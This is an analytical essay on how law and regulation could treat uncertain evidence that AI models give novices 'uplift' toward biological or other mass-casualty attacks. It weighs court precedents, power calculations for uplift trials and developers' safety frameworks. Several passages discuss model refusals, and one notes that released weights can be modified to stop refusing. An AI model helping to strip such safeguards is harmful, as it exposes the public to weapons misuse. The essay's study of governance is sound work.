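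The court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, and required it to act faster on the air pollution, where the evidence was stronger. Reserve had proposed a site that would cost about $243 million. Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* notes that the plant produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, so an immediate shutdown would have been very costly. Reserve stopped dumping in the lake in 1980.

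### *Ethyl*

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) concerned lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years. Manufacturers argued that the agency first had to prove actual, or at least probable, harm.

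A panel of three judges agreed with the manufacturers, reasoning that the only convincing proof of future harm is harm that has already happened. The full court reversed, five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one.

Wright explained that proof was hard to get because lead emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, there was no proper control group because everybody breathed them, and it would be wrong to poison people in an experiment. The court therefore would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and preliminary results, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". Wright also noted an earlier case in which the chance of a nuclear reactor disaster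 was so low that regulators needed to give it only minimal consideration.

In a footnote, Wright contrasted the 95% certainty that scientists require with the 51% that civil courts require. This wrongly treats a 5% significance level as a 95% probability, but the ruling rests on the word "endanger", so the error does not affect it. Another section of the same Act covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which Wright read as requiring proof of actual harm before the agency could regulate. In 1977 Congress made the precautionary meaning clearer by extending the fuel provision to emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

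The manufacturers also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous "in and of itself" before the EPA could regulate it. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but together they are. This reasoning would matter for AI because an uplift trial measures only what one more tool adds. If novices can already get help from five models, the developer of a sixth might truthfully say that it adds almost nothing, and the other developers might truthfully say the same of theirs. An agency that could consider the models' combined effect would not have to accept that defense.

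The lead and asbestos cases have two weaknesses as precedents for uplift. First, lead and asbestos were already known to injure people at high doses, and the uncertainty was about lower doses. There is no comparable record of novices causing mass casualties with a model's help. The nearest equivalent is that novices did much better on written biology problems when they used models, but this doesn't show that such help leads to injury. Second, neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act gives an agency a power like the EPA's to restrict a product because it endangers the public.

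### The Benzene decision

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited precaution in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without direct evidence of leukemia at 10. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

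The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that a safe workplace does not mean a risk-free one, so OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Congress sometimes makes manufacturers prove that their products are safe, as it did for pesticides, but it did not do so in this statute. Stevens worried about how far OSHA's policy could reach, since a federal list named 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens.

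This fell far short of requiring statistical significance. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". In his example, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from inhaling gasoline vapors significant. He agreed with the dissenters that where to draw the line between the two is largely a policy decision.

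Industry witnesses had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. OSHA could perhaps have called that risk significant, but it refused to rely on the estimate.

Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that nothing in the statute supported a requirement to quantify risk, and that such requirements force agencies to choose between inaction and "pretending more certainty than they really feel". That is a real danger when the data are poor. But OSHA produced a quantitative assessment after the ruling and set the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the requirement delayed protection for years but did not prevent it.

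Only three of the nine justices joined the passage about "more likely than not", although a fourth agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk. If a court applied the passage to a similarly worded AI statute, the outcome could depend on how the agency described the risk. The pooled Active Site data give roughly a 13% chance that models at least double a novice's success on a typical laboratory task. The agency would lose if it defined the significant risk as an actual doubling, because 13% is well short of 50%. But if it defined the risk as a 13% chance of a doubling that could cause mass casualties, it could argue that this risk already exists, much as a worker who will probably stay healthy still faces a one-in-a-thousand risk.

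The second description fits Stevens's examples better, but a court might resist it because one in a thousand is the rate at which workers would die, while the 13% reflects how little anyone knows about the models. If ignorance always counted as risk, an agency could meet its burden by doing no research.

### The European position

In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Regulators feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. Pfizer sued over the ban on virginiamycin, which it made. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm.

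In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, held that regulators need not wait for "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". But according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, they may not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including that the EU had misapplied the precautionary principle.

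Without this requirement, a regulator could justify almost any measure by running a very small trial, since a small sample can be enough to make the upper end of a confidence interval high. In the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, the upper end was a risk ratio of about 20. The Active Site trial offers more than a wide interval, because the pooled results favor uplift and, for nearly every intermediate step, more people reached it with models than without. A European court would probably not call that conjecture, although it might ask why results from mid-2025 models should apply to a newer one.

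The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out guidelines for deciding how to act on uncertain risks. edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* quotes its advice to begin with a scientific evaluation "as complete as possible" that identifies the uncertainty at each stage. In a press release about the guidelines, the European Commission (2000) said that measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. It added that regulators should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and review measures as new data arrive. Under these guidelines, a regulator could not restrict one developer's AI model and ignore a rival's equally capable one.

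The European Commission allowed regulators to make a producer prove the absence of danger, but only case by case. The EU AI Act similarly leaves it to the developer of a very large model to substantiate its claim that the model poses no systemic risk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

Two AI developers took precautions before any regulator required them. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 protections, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had reached this level, but could no longer clearly rule that out as it had for earlier models.

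Under Anthropic's policy at the time, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic had in effect required itself to show safety first, but failing to do so triggered safeguards rather than a ban. These included classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous biology and tighter security against theft of the model. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, but did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

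In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the system card that it was treating the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, even though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI presented this as a precaution, which is closer to the rule that uncertainty justifies action.

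The threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The baseline therefore excludes help from rival chatbots, as it does under SB 53. A trial like Active Site's measures something slightly different, because its control group used the internet of 2025.

Both decisions also had a practical reason. According to the account of the Active Site trial published by METR, classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts work on safeguards only after a trial has shown it needs them must either delay its next model or release it without them. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to find and fix mistakes.

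These decisions are not legal precedents. Each company judged its own evidence and can rewrite its own rules. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### How probable does uplift have to be?

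Under the rule derived earlier for weighing errors, if missing real uplift is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, precautionary action is justified once the probability of uplift above the margin exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

Four of the six probabilities of a doubling calculated earlier from the Active Site data are above 5% and two are below, so even with a 19-to-1 ratio, the answer depends on the task and the prior.

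With a flat prior, there is a 2.5% chance that the true effect lies above the upper end of a 95% interval. A regulator who acts whenever that upper end is above the margin is therefore treating a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who thinks a miss is only 19 times as bad should use the upper end of a 90% interval, which is a less cautious rule.

The ratio also depends on which measure the regulator proposes. Suppose a model that really doubled novices' success would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. If safeguards cost $5 million a year and would prevent all of that harm, missing the uplift costs a net $95 million a year, 19 times the cost of a false alarm. The table gives the threshold for this measure and two others, using invented costs and assuming that each would prevent all the harm.

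| Measure | Yearly cost | Justified if the chance of a doubling exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accounts for suspicious requests | $1 million | 1% |
| Blocking some biology questions | $5 million | 5% |
| Withdrawing the model | $50 million | 50% |

The 13% chance of a doubling on a typical laboratory task would justify blocking some questions but not withdrawing the model. If blocking prevented only half the harm, the threshold for blocking would rise to 10%, still below 13%. The Eighth Circuit reached a similar compromise, without such a calculation, when it ordered Reserve to move its waste but let the plant stay open.

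### Risks on both sides

The law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every uncertain risk forbids the precautions too. Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from harmful medicines but also keeps useful ones from them. A rule that held back an AI model until its developer had ruled out any uplift could slow work on vaccines, and that delay might also lead to deaths.

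This objection is serious against any rule that counts only the harm from acting too late, but much weaker against a rule that counts both kinds of error, as the formula does and the European Commission recommends. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that regulators consider what the precautions cost. But the formula gives bad results if its inputs are bad. If someone claims that an attack would do infinite harm, the threshold falls to zero and every model fails. The EU's ban on basing precautions on purely hypothetical risks and Wright's example of the nuclear reactor both rule out that argument.

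Much of the burden of precaution falls on biologists, because someone developing a vaccine may ask the same questions as someone planning an attack. Sharma and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across a sample of ordinary traffic. That average is a poor measure of the burden on virologists, because most users never ask about viruses. The METR account predicts that wrongful refusals will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. Developers can reduce the burden by narrowing their filters and exempting laboratories whose identity and purpose they have checked, though attackers could impersonate an exempt laboratory.

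A further objection is that no trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, because every interval has some width. A developer who had to show that would always fail, just as no employer could have satisfied OSHA that a carcinogen was perfectly safe. The METR account recommends that researchers spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more time working out how to tell when future models are dangerous.

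Stating a margin answers part of this objection, because a developer can sometimes meet a demand to rule out a doubling, at least for one task. The Active Site trial could not rule out a doubling in the core sequence, but it did rule one out in cell culture, where the upper limit among everyone randomized was 1.62. A large company can also afford better evidence. The whole trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is less than 0.4% of the annual revenue at which SB 53's rules for large developers begin to apply.

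Precaution is also easier to defend when the regulator or company can undo it. If a later trial shows that a filter is unnecessary, the developer can remove it within days, and the only loss is the questions it blocked in the meantime. In the OSHA case, Justice Stevens suggested that the agency could require medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, to check whether it had set the limit too high. An AI regulator could likewise tolerate some uncertainty about uplift if the developer monitored how people used the model and reported signs of misuse.

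The METR account proposes trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model between them, and would allow a company to run a somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely. That works only while the company controls the model and can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows greater risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, it cannot recall them. An imprecise null result is therefore a much weaker reason to publish a model's weights than to offer the model through a service that the company can change or shut down.

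## Can an underpowered null result establish in law that there is no uplift?

In 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, after an uplift trial that compared it with another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", but the trial was far too small to support that conclusion and had the wrong comparison group. A court could still rule for Reflection if the opposing party had to prove uplift, but the ruling would mean only that that party had failed to prove it.

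### Reflection's trial of Beam

The trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), had 20 participants with no scientific education beyond school and at most an undergraduate education in other subjects. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, without knowing which model they were using. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with no help except the model. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

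Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that user, the Kimi K3 mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection warned that estimates from 20 people were uncertain, that one plan could shift a group's average, and that the result might not apply to other biological threats. It called the study "not statistically significant" and treated it as one piece of evidence among several. But it cited the small sample and the outlier as reasons to conclude that neither model offers material uplift, when they are reasons to conclude very little. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a similarly imprecise pilot by Los Alamos researchers, calls for more participants.

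Reflection's outlier may also matter more than its averages, because one capable person is enough to cause a catastrophe. One of the ten people using Kimi K3 made substantial progress. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who could do the same runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

### What ten failures can rule out

None of the ten Beam users came close to a complete plan. If each person's chance of success with a model is r, the chance that ten people all fail is (1 − r)¹⁰. That falls to 5% when r is

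1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If ten people all fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is therefore about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 people with no successes.

A trial comparing two groups of ten people can easily miss real uplift. If nobody in one group succeeds, at least five people in the other must succeed for a two-sided Fisher's exact test to be significant at the 5% level. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 20%, only about one trial in 30 would produce that result.

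The trial also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. If both models had tripled people's chances of success, the two groups would have looked alike. Reflection chose its comparison because it assesses "marginal risk", meaning the risk Beam adds beyond the open-weight models people can already download. For that purpose, Beam's lower scores are mildly reassuring, but they don't support a claim that neither model offers uplift. They would also be of little use in a dispute under SB 53, which doesn't count information as public if people can get it only from AI models.

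A trial without a control group can limit uplift in percentage points, because uplift can't exceed the success rate of people using the model. If all ten users fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on uplift is 26 percentage points. But the trial can't limit the risk ratio, however many users fail, because people with only the internet might succeed even less often.

### Showing that uplift is below a margin

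A null result in an ordinary significance test means only that the data did not lead researchers to reject the assumption that the model makes no difference. To show that uplift is small, researchers have to reverse the test by assuming that uplift is at least as large as the margin and trying to reject that assumption.

In an equivalence test, the whole confidence interval must lie between a lower and an upper margin. The FDA uses one to compare how much of a drug reaches the blood from a generic and from the original, and the 90% interval for the ratio must generally lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A small trial is not always underpowered. A few dozen volunteers are often enough for this test, because each takes both versions and the researchers measure concentrations instead of counting rare successes.

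Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests, which have only one margin, to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount. Uplift trials need a one-sided test of this kind because regulators are concerned only with whether a model makes attackers more competent. At the one-sided 5% level, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval must lie below the margin. The main result of Active Site's laboratory trial was a risk ratio of 0.79, and the upper end of its 90% interval is about 2.3, so the trial did not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

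The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − p) / p] / (ln m)².

Here p is the success rate, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups, and m is the margin as a risk ratio. The figure 1.645 sets the one-sided significance level at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. In this test, power is the chance of excluding the margin when the model makes no difference.

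In the internet group of the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5 of 76 people completed the core tasks, or 6.6%. That is 71 failures to 5 successes, so (1 − p) / p is 14.2. For a margin of 2, the calculation is

n = 2 × 6.18 × 14.2 / 0.480 ≈ 365.

For a margin of 1.5, the last figure falls from 0.480 to 0.164, and n rises to about 1,070. The table gives approximate group sizes for other success rates.

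| Margin to exclude | 1% succeed without the model | 6.6% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7,450 | 1,070 | 300 |
| Twofold | 2,550 | 365 | 105 |
| Threefold | 1,010 | 145 | 40 |

With 76 people in each group, Active Site's trial had only about a 30% chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the models gave no uplift. The trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial large enough to rule out a doubling would cost about $9 million, and one large enough to rule out a 1.5-fold rise would cost about $27 million.

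These figures also assume that the model makes no difference. If it multiplied success by 1.32, which is the pooled estimate for Active Site's core tasks, a trial would need about 885 people per group to rule out a doubling. A developer whose model gives a small, tolerable uplift therefore needs a larger trial than one whose model gives none.

The choice of task matters as much as the number of people. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, because an easy task hides uplift. But the table shows that hard tasks need far more people. On an easy task, a trial can exclude a doubling of the success rate without showing much about the model. Active Site's trial did this on its cell culture task, where 55% of the internet group succeeded. The result was almost guaranteed, because double that rate would be more than 100%.

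An absolute gain is easier to exclude when successes are rare. By the equivalent formula for differences, 76 people per group are enough to exclude a gain of ten percentage points when the success rate is 6.6%, and Active Site's trial did exclude a gain that large.

Poor methods are a particular danger in this kind of test because they help a developer who hopes to show that there is no effect, whereas in an ordinary trial they usually hurt researchers who hope to find one. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, or people in both groups lose interest, the groups' results become more alike. For the same reason, drug regulators ask whether a trial has "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a difference that exists.

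An uplift trial could show that it can detect help by adding a group with an expert tutor. If the tutored group also failed, the task was too hard for the trial to detect help from any source. The Beam trial had no such group, so its many zeros might be due to the five-hour limit as much as to the models.

### When the claimant has the burden

In most American settings where uplift could be at issue, the plaintiff must prove it, so a developer may win without a trial. Under *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), a defendant in federal court can ask for judgment before trial by pointing out that the plaintiff has no evidence on an essential part of the claim. The defendant doesn't have to disprove that part. The California rule, from *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield* (2001), is slightly more demanding, because the defendant must offer evidence to support its argument that the plaintiff lacks the necessary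 proof and cannot reasonably get it.

A weak null result is most useful to a developer when the claimant has some evidence of uplift, such as written tests or chat transcripts, and the case is close. It might then keep the probability of uplift below 50%. But a ruling that the claimant has not proved uplift is not a finding that there is none.

The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *One Lot Emerald Cut Stones v. United States* (1972). A man had entered the country without declaring some emeralds and a ring. After a criminal court acquitted him of smuggling, the government sued for forfeiture of the jewels. The Court rejected his argument that the acquittal had settled the matter, because an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution left a reasonable doubt, while forfeiture requires only a preponderance of the evidence.

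A developer that won such a case could truthfully announce that the plaintiff had failed to prove uplift, but it would risk a new claim for making a misleading statement if it said a court had found that its model gives no uplift.

### When the developer has the burden

The same null result will usually not be enough if the developer has to prove there is no uplift. Reflection's trial could not meet even the preponderance standard, because it had no internet-only group and so gives no estimate of uplift compared with using the internet alone. A judge who thought uplift likely before seeing the trial's results would have little reason to change their mind.

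Active Site's data are better, and the outcome would depend on what the developer had to prove. Four of the six probabilities of any uplift calculated earlier from those data are above 50%, so a developer could not count on proving that there was none. But all six probabilities of a doubling are below 30%, so a developer that had to prove only that its models did not double novices' success on those tasks could meet a preponderance standard. It could do so even though the confidence interval for the main result extends past 2, because showing that the uplift is probably below a margin is much easier than excluding that margin at the 5% level.

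That argument is weaker than it looks when the probability comes mostly from the prior. A judge might also hold the lack of a larger trial against the developer. The existing rules that put the burden of proof on developers also require them to support a broader claim. To escape the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, for example, a company has to substantiate a claim about its whole model, not just about one set of laboratory tasks.

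Either side can lose on the same inconclusive evidence if it bears the burden of proof. In *Medtronic v. Mirowski Family Ventures* (2014), a company that made heart devices under license asked a court to declare that some of its products did not infringe a patent, and the Supreme Court held that the patent owner still had to prove infringement. Justice Breyer warned that if the burden fell on whichever side sued, the company might fail to prove that it did not infringe, and the owner might then sue and fail to prove infringement. Two courts could likewise hear the same uplift trial, and one could rule that the developer had not proved its model safe while the other ruled that the claimant had not proved it dangerous.

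### Who is bound by the ruling

Under the doctrine of issue preclusion, a party that has fully litigated an issue and lost generally can't litigate it again if the decision on that issue was essential to the judgment. American courts usually apply this even when the party lost because its evidence was too weak. Suppose California's Attorney General sued Reflection, lost because the state had not proved that Beam gives uplift, and then found a larger experimental trial. The state probably couldn't reopen that issue against Reflection. Between those two parties, the failure of proof would have almost the same practical effect as a finding of no uplift.

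That effect is narrow. The *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception if the burden of proof has moved to the other side or was much heavier in the first case than in the second. A judgment that California had not proved uplift would therefore not help Reflection in a later case where Reflection had to disprove uplift. If a jury found for the company without giving reasons, nobody could tell whether it had rejected the uplift claim or some other part of the case. A suit about a new version of the model would also raise a new issue.

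If a developer defeated one claimant, others would generally still be free to sue. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast had sued for government records and lost, and his friend then sued for the same records. The Supreme Court refused to bar the second suit merely because the two men had similar interests. But a single finding that a developer's model gives uplift could count against the developer in many suits. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Court let shareholders use a finding that a company had issued a misleading statement, although the finding came from a separate case brought by the government.

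### OSHA's rule on negative studies

In 1980 OSHA, the workplace safety agency in the Benzene case, adopted an unusually explicit rule on how to weigh negative studies, as part of its policy on carcinogens. Under the policy's *General provisions for the use of human and animal data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), positive results generally outweigh negative studies of people. Statistical tests help to decide whether a result is positive, but they are not the only means.

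OSHA's *Criteria for consideration of arguments on certain issues*, section 1990.144 of the same regulations, sets out when the agency will consider a "non-positive" study of people. The study must meet three conditions:

- The workers had at least 20 years of exposure, and researchers followed them for at least 30 years after it began.
- There are documented reasons for predicting where in the body the substance would cause cancer.
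- The group was large enough for researchers to have detected a 50% increase in cancer at any of the predicted sites.

The section was still formally in force in August 2026, when OSHA's *Regulations (Standards - 29 CFR)* listed it. It applies only to possible carcinogens in workplaces, but each condition addresses a weakness that an uplift trial can share. A trial can be too short for anyone to succeed, researchers can choose the outcome after seeing the data, and the groups can be too small. The rule doesn't define "large enough" in terms of power. Detecting a 50% relative increase from Active Site's 6.6%, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, would take about 860 people per group.

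OSHA drops the size condition when someone uses a negative study to set an upper limit on the risk rather than to argue that there is none, but the study must include specific data on how much exposure the workers had. Dropping the condition makes sense because a small study produces a high upper limit and so can't give much false reassurance. Ten failures with Beam would be useless as proof that its users can't succeed, but they would support the claim that the success rate was probably below 26%.

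The rule treats positive and negative studies differently in order to protect workers, not because of a statistical principle. It sets no minimum size for positive studies, although small studies can produce false alarms. A court with no statute or regulation favoring one side would need some other reason to treat positive and negative trials so differently.

### *Public Citizen v. Tyson*

In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), the D.C. Circuit considered a negative study. OSHA had cut the long-term exposure limit for ethylene oxide, a gas used in manufacturing and to sterilize hospital instruments, from 50 parts per million to 1. An association of companies that used the gas argued that the evidence of harm was too weak.

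A researcher named Morgan followed workers at an ethylene oxide plant for 22 years, found no leukemia, and told OSHA that the study should count as negative evidence. The court accepted other experts' view that it was "inconclusive rather than negative" on leukemia, the same words Kaye and Stern use for null results with low power. Exposure in most of the plant's production areas was too low to detect when measured in 1977. The study also found significantly more pancreatic cancer and Hodgkin's disease than expected, so its overall result was not reassuring.

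A Swedish study of 230 workers found three cases of leukemia where researchers expected 0.2. When an outcome is this rare, a small positive study can be much more informative than a small negative one. If the gas were harmless, chance would produce three or more cases in only about one in 900 such studies. But if the gas raised the risk fivefold, a study of that size would still find no cases 37% of the time. Similarly, in an uplift trial on a very hard task, a few successes in the model group could be striking, while no successes would mean little.

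OSHA had the burden of showing a significant risk, but it didn't have to prove each point separately. The companies attacked the studies one by one, and McGowan answered that this ignored what each study added to the whole. He accepted that every study had flaws and that the human studies were not conclusive alone. But experiments on rats supported them, and the combined evidence was enough for a reasonable person to conclude that the gas causes cancer.

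The ruling doesn't require agencies to disregard weak null results. The court reviewed OSHA's judgment under a deferential test that would have required it to uphold any reasonable reading of the evidence. It also ruled against OSHA on one point, finding that the record did not support the agency's decision not to set a separate limit for short exposures. An agency that declined to regulate an AI model, citing a weak null trial, could lose for the same reason.

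A contrary study also failed to help industry in a 1984 challenge to OSHA's limit on arsenic in workplace air. According to a summary in Environmental Law Reporter (1984), the court found the study "not even on a par" with the agency's evidence because the study's methods had more serious flaws.

### Why the Bendectin studies were different

Courts rely on null results when the studies are large and numerous, as they were for the morning sickness drug Bendectin. In *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld a judge's decision to set aside a jury's award to a child with limb defects. The court thought the chemistry and animal experiments her expert relied on were insufficient against so much contrary evidence from human studies.

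Those studies came close to proving that there was no effect large enough to matter. McKeigue and colleagues combined them in 1994 and estimated a relative risk of 0.95 for birth defects, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.04. That interval excludes an increase of more than about 4% in birth defects overall, though increases in rarer individual defects are harder to rule out.

The courts still framed their decisions as failures of proof. In a 1985 Ohio trial that combined hundreds of lawsuits, the court asked the jury whether the plaintiffs had established that Bendectin causes birth defects, and the jury answered no. Families outside that trial continued to sue, including those in *Daubert*. The evidence was also good enough when a manufacturer had the burden of proof. In 2013 the FDA approved a new drug with the same two active ingredients, and approval required the manufacturer to show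 that the drug was safe.

AI developers will find it hard to build a record like Bendectin's. Bendectin's ingredients stayed the same for years while researchers studied tens of thousands of pregnancies. An AI model may have a successor within months, so ten null trials of ten different models do not add up to one large trial of any of them.

### One model, one population

Even a large null trial may be too narrow to settle the question before a court or regulator. Reflection's participants had no scientific background and planned for a single virus. Their results provide little evidence about a biology graduate, who might ask better questions and notice the model's mistakes. Under a law that covers help to anyone, showing no uplift would require evidence about more than novices.

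The trial also tested a model that its users couldn't alter. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in a separate test. If refusals caused some of the zeros in the trial, the result doesn't apply to a copy modified to stop refusing, and anyone can try to make such a copy once the weights are public. People may also get better results from the same weights later, with better prompts or by connecting the model to other software.

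A court would weigh the trial against Reflection's other tests. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the 31% needed to beat the median expert. It scored 52% on a written virology test where experts averaged 21.1%. But it came eleventh of 13 on each of two computer-based biological design tasks. Reflection is right that tests of a model's knowledge don't measure how much it helps a person, but these results make some uplift on written work more plausible, especially since novices in an earlier trial did several times better on virology questions with models than without. The ten failed plans in Reflection's trial are weak evidence against such uplift.

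### How much credit a weak null deserves

A weak null result is still some evidence against large effects, though almost none against small ones. Suppose a judge thought it equally likely that 30% or only 3% of novices could write a workable plan with a model. If ten novices tried and all failed, that result would be about 26 times more probable under the 3% rate, so the chance of the higher rate would fall from 50% to about 4%. If the choice were between 6% and 3%, the same result would lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 42%.

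Consistency is another reason to count such results. A court that lets a claimant rely on a positive but non-significant trial can't fairly ignore a negative one of the same size and quality. If judges heard only the positive trials, they would overestimate uplift even if every researcher were honest.

It is dangerous to treat an underpowered null result as proof that there is no uplift. If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with ten people in each group would produce a null result more than 99% of the time. A developer could therefore almost guarantee a null result by keeping the trial small. A developer that paid for a trial of 730 people would be much more likely to detect the uplift and create evidence against itself. If courts and regulators gave a null result from either trial the same credit, they would put the more careful developer at a disadvantage.

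If null results earned no credit, a company would have little legal reason to run trials that could only hurt it. It makes more sense to count a trial as evidence only against the effects that its confidence interval makes unlikely. Reflection could then cite ten failures as evidence that fewer than about a quarter of similar novices would succeed with Beam. To claim that fewer than 1% would succeed, it would have to test hundreds more people, some of whom might succeed.

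## How could a legal threshold be written so that a trial can settle it?

A trial can settle a legal threshold if the threshold is a number and the rule states in advance what happens when the trial's interval includes that number. A phrase like "significantly help" meets neither condition. Before anyone sees the data, a workable rule has to fix:

- the comparison tools, such as the internet with or without other AI models
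- the population, including its members' scientific training and skill with AI
- the endpoint, meaning the task and what counts as success
- the margin, as a ratio or in percentage points
- the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses
- the burden of proof
- the consequence of an inconclusive result

Researchers can advise on most of this list. But a legislature or regulator has to choose the burden of proof and the consequence of an inconclusive result, because those choices depend on which mistakes a society would rather make.

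### Amazon's threshold framework

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns the language of several companies' safety policies into measurable criteria. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, then applied these criteria to an unreleased model. Each of the 527 participants wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field.

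A control group used only the internet, and a model group also had the model. A crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. This design measures uplift both in writing a plan from scratch ("generative") and in improving an existing one ("revisionist").

Amazon counts uplift as material if at least one metric shows an increase that is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for multiple comparisons, and is at least 10% of the metric's scale. That metric must meet both conditions in the generative comparison and in the revisionist one.

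| Domain | Participants | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No | Some revisionist uplift on operational metrics, none on technical ones |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No | Least concern of the four |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes | Significant generative uplift on technical metrics |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No | No material uplift |

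(The group sizes add up to 531, four more than the stated total.) The chemical result shows why a law should distinguish expert-level help from uplift, two things that California's SB 53 makes it easy to confuse. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift.

The radiological finding is less clear than it appears in the table. Amazon's rule required the same metric to pass in both comparisons. In explaining the result, Gupta and colleagues mention only generative uplift and don't name a metric that also passed in the revisionist comparison. They call the uplift "confirmed" in one place and only "slightly above" the threshold in another. A court would want each metric's figures from both comparisons before accepting that the model had crossed the threshold.

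A fixed margin in percentage points can miss a large relative increase when success is rare, which is the case a law about catastrophes is mostly concerned with. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the figure without the model had been zero, the increase would have been 2.6 percentage points, far below the required ten, so this metric could not have triggered the rule.

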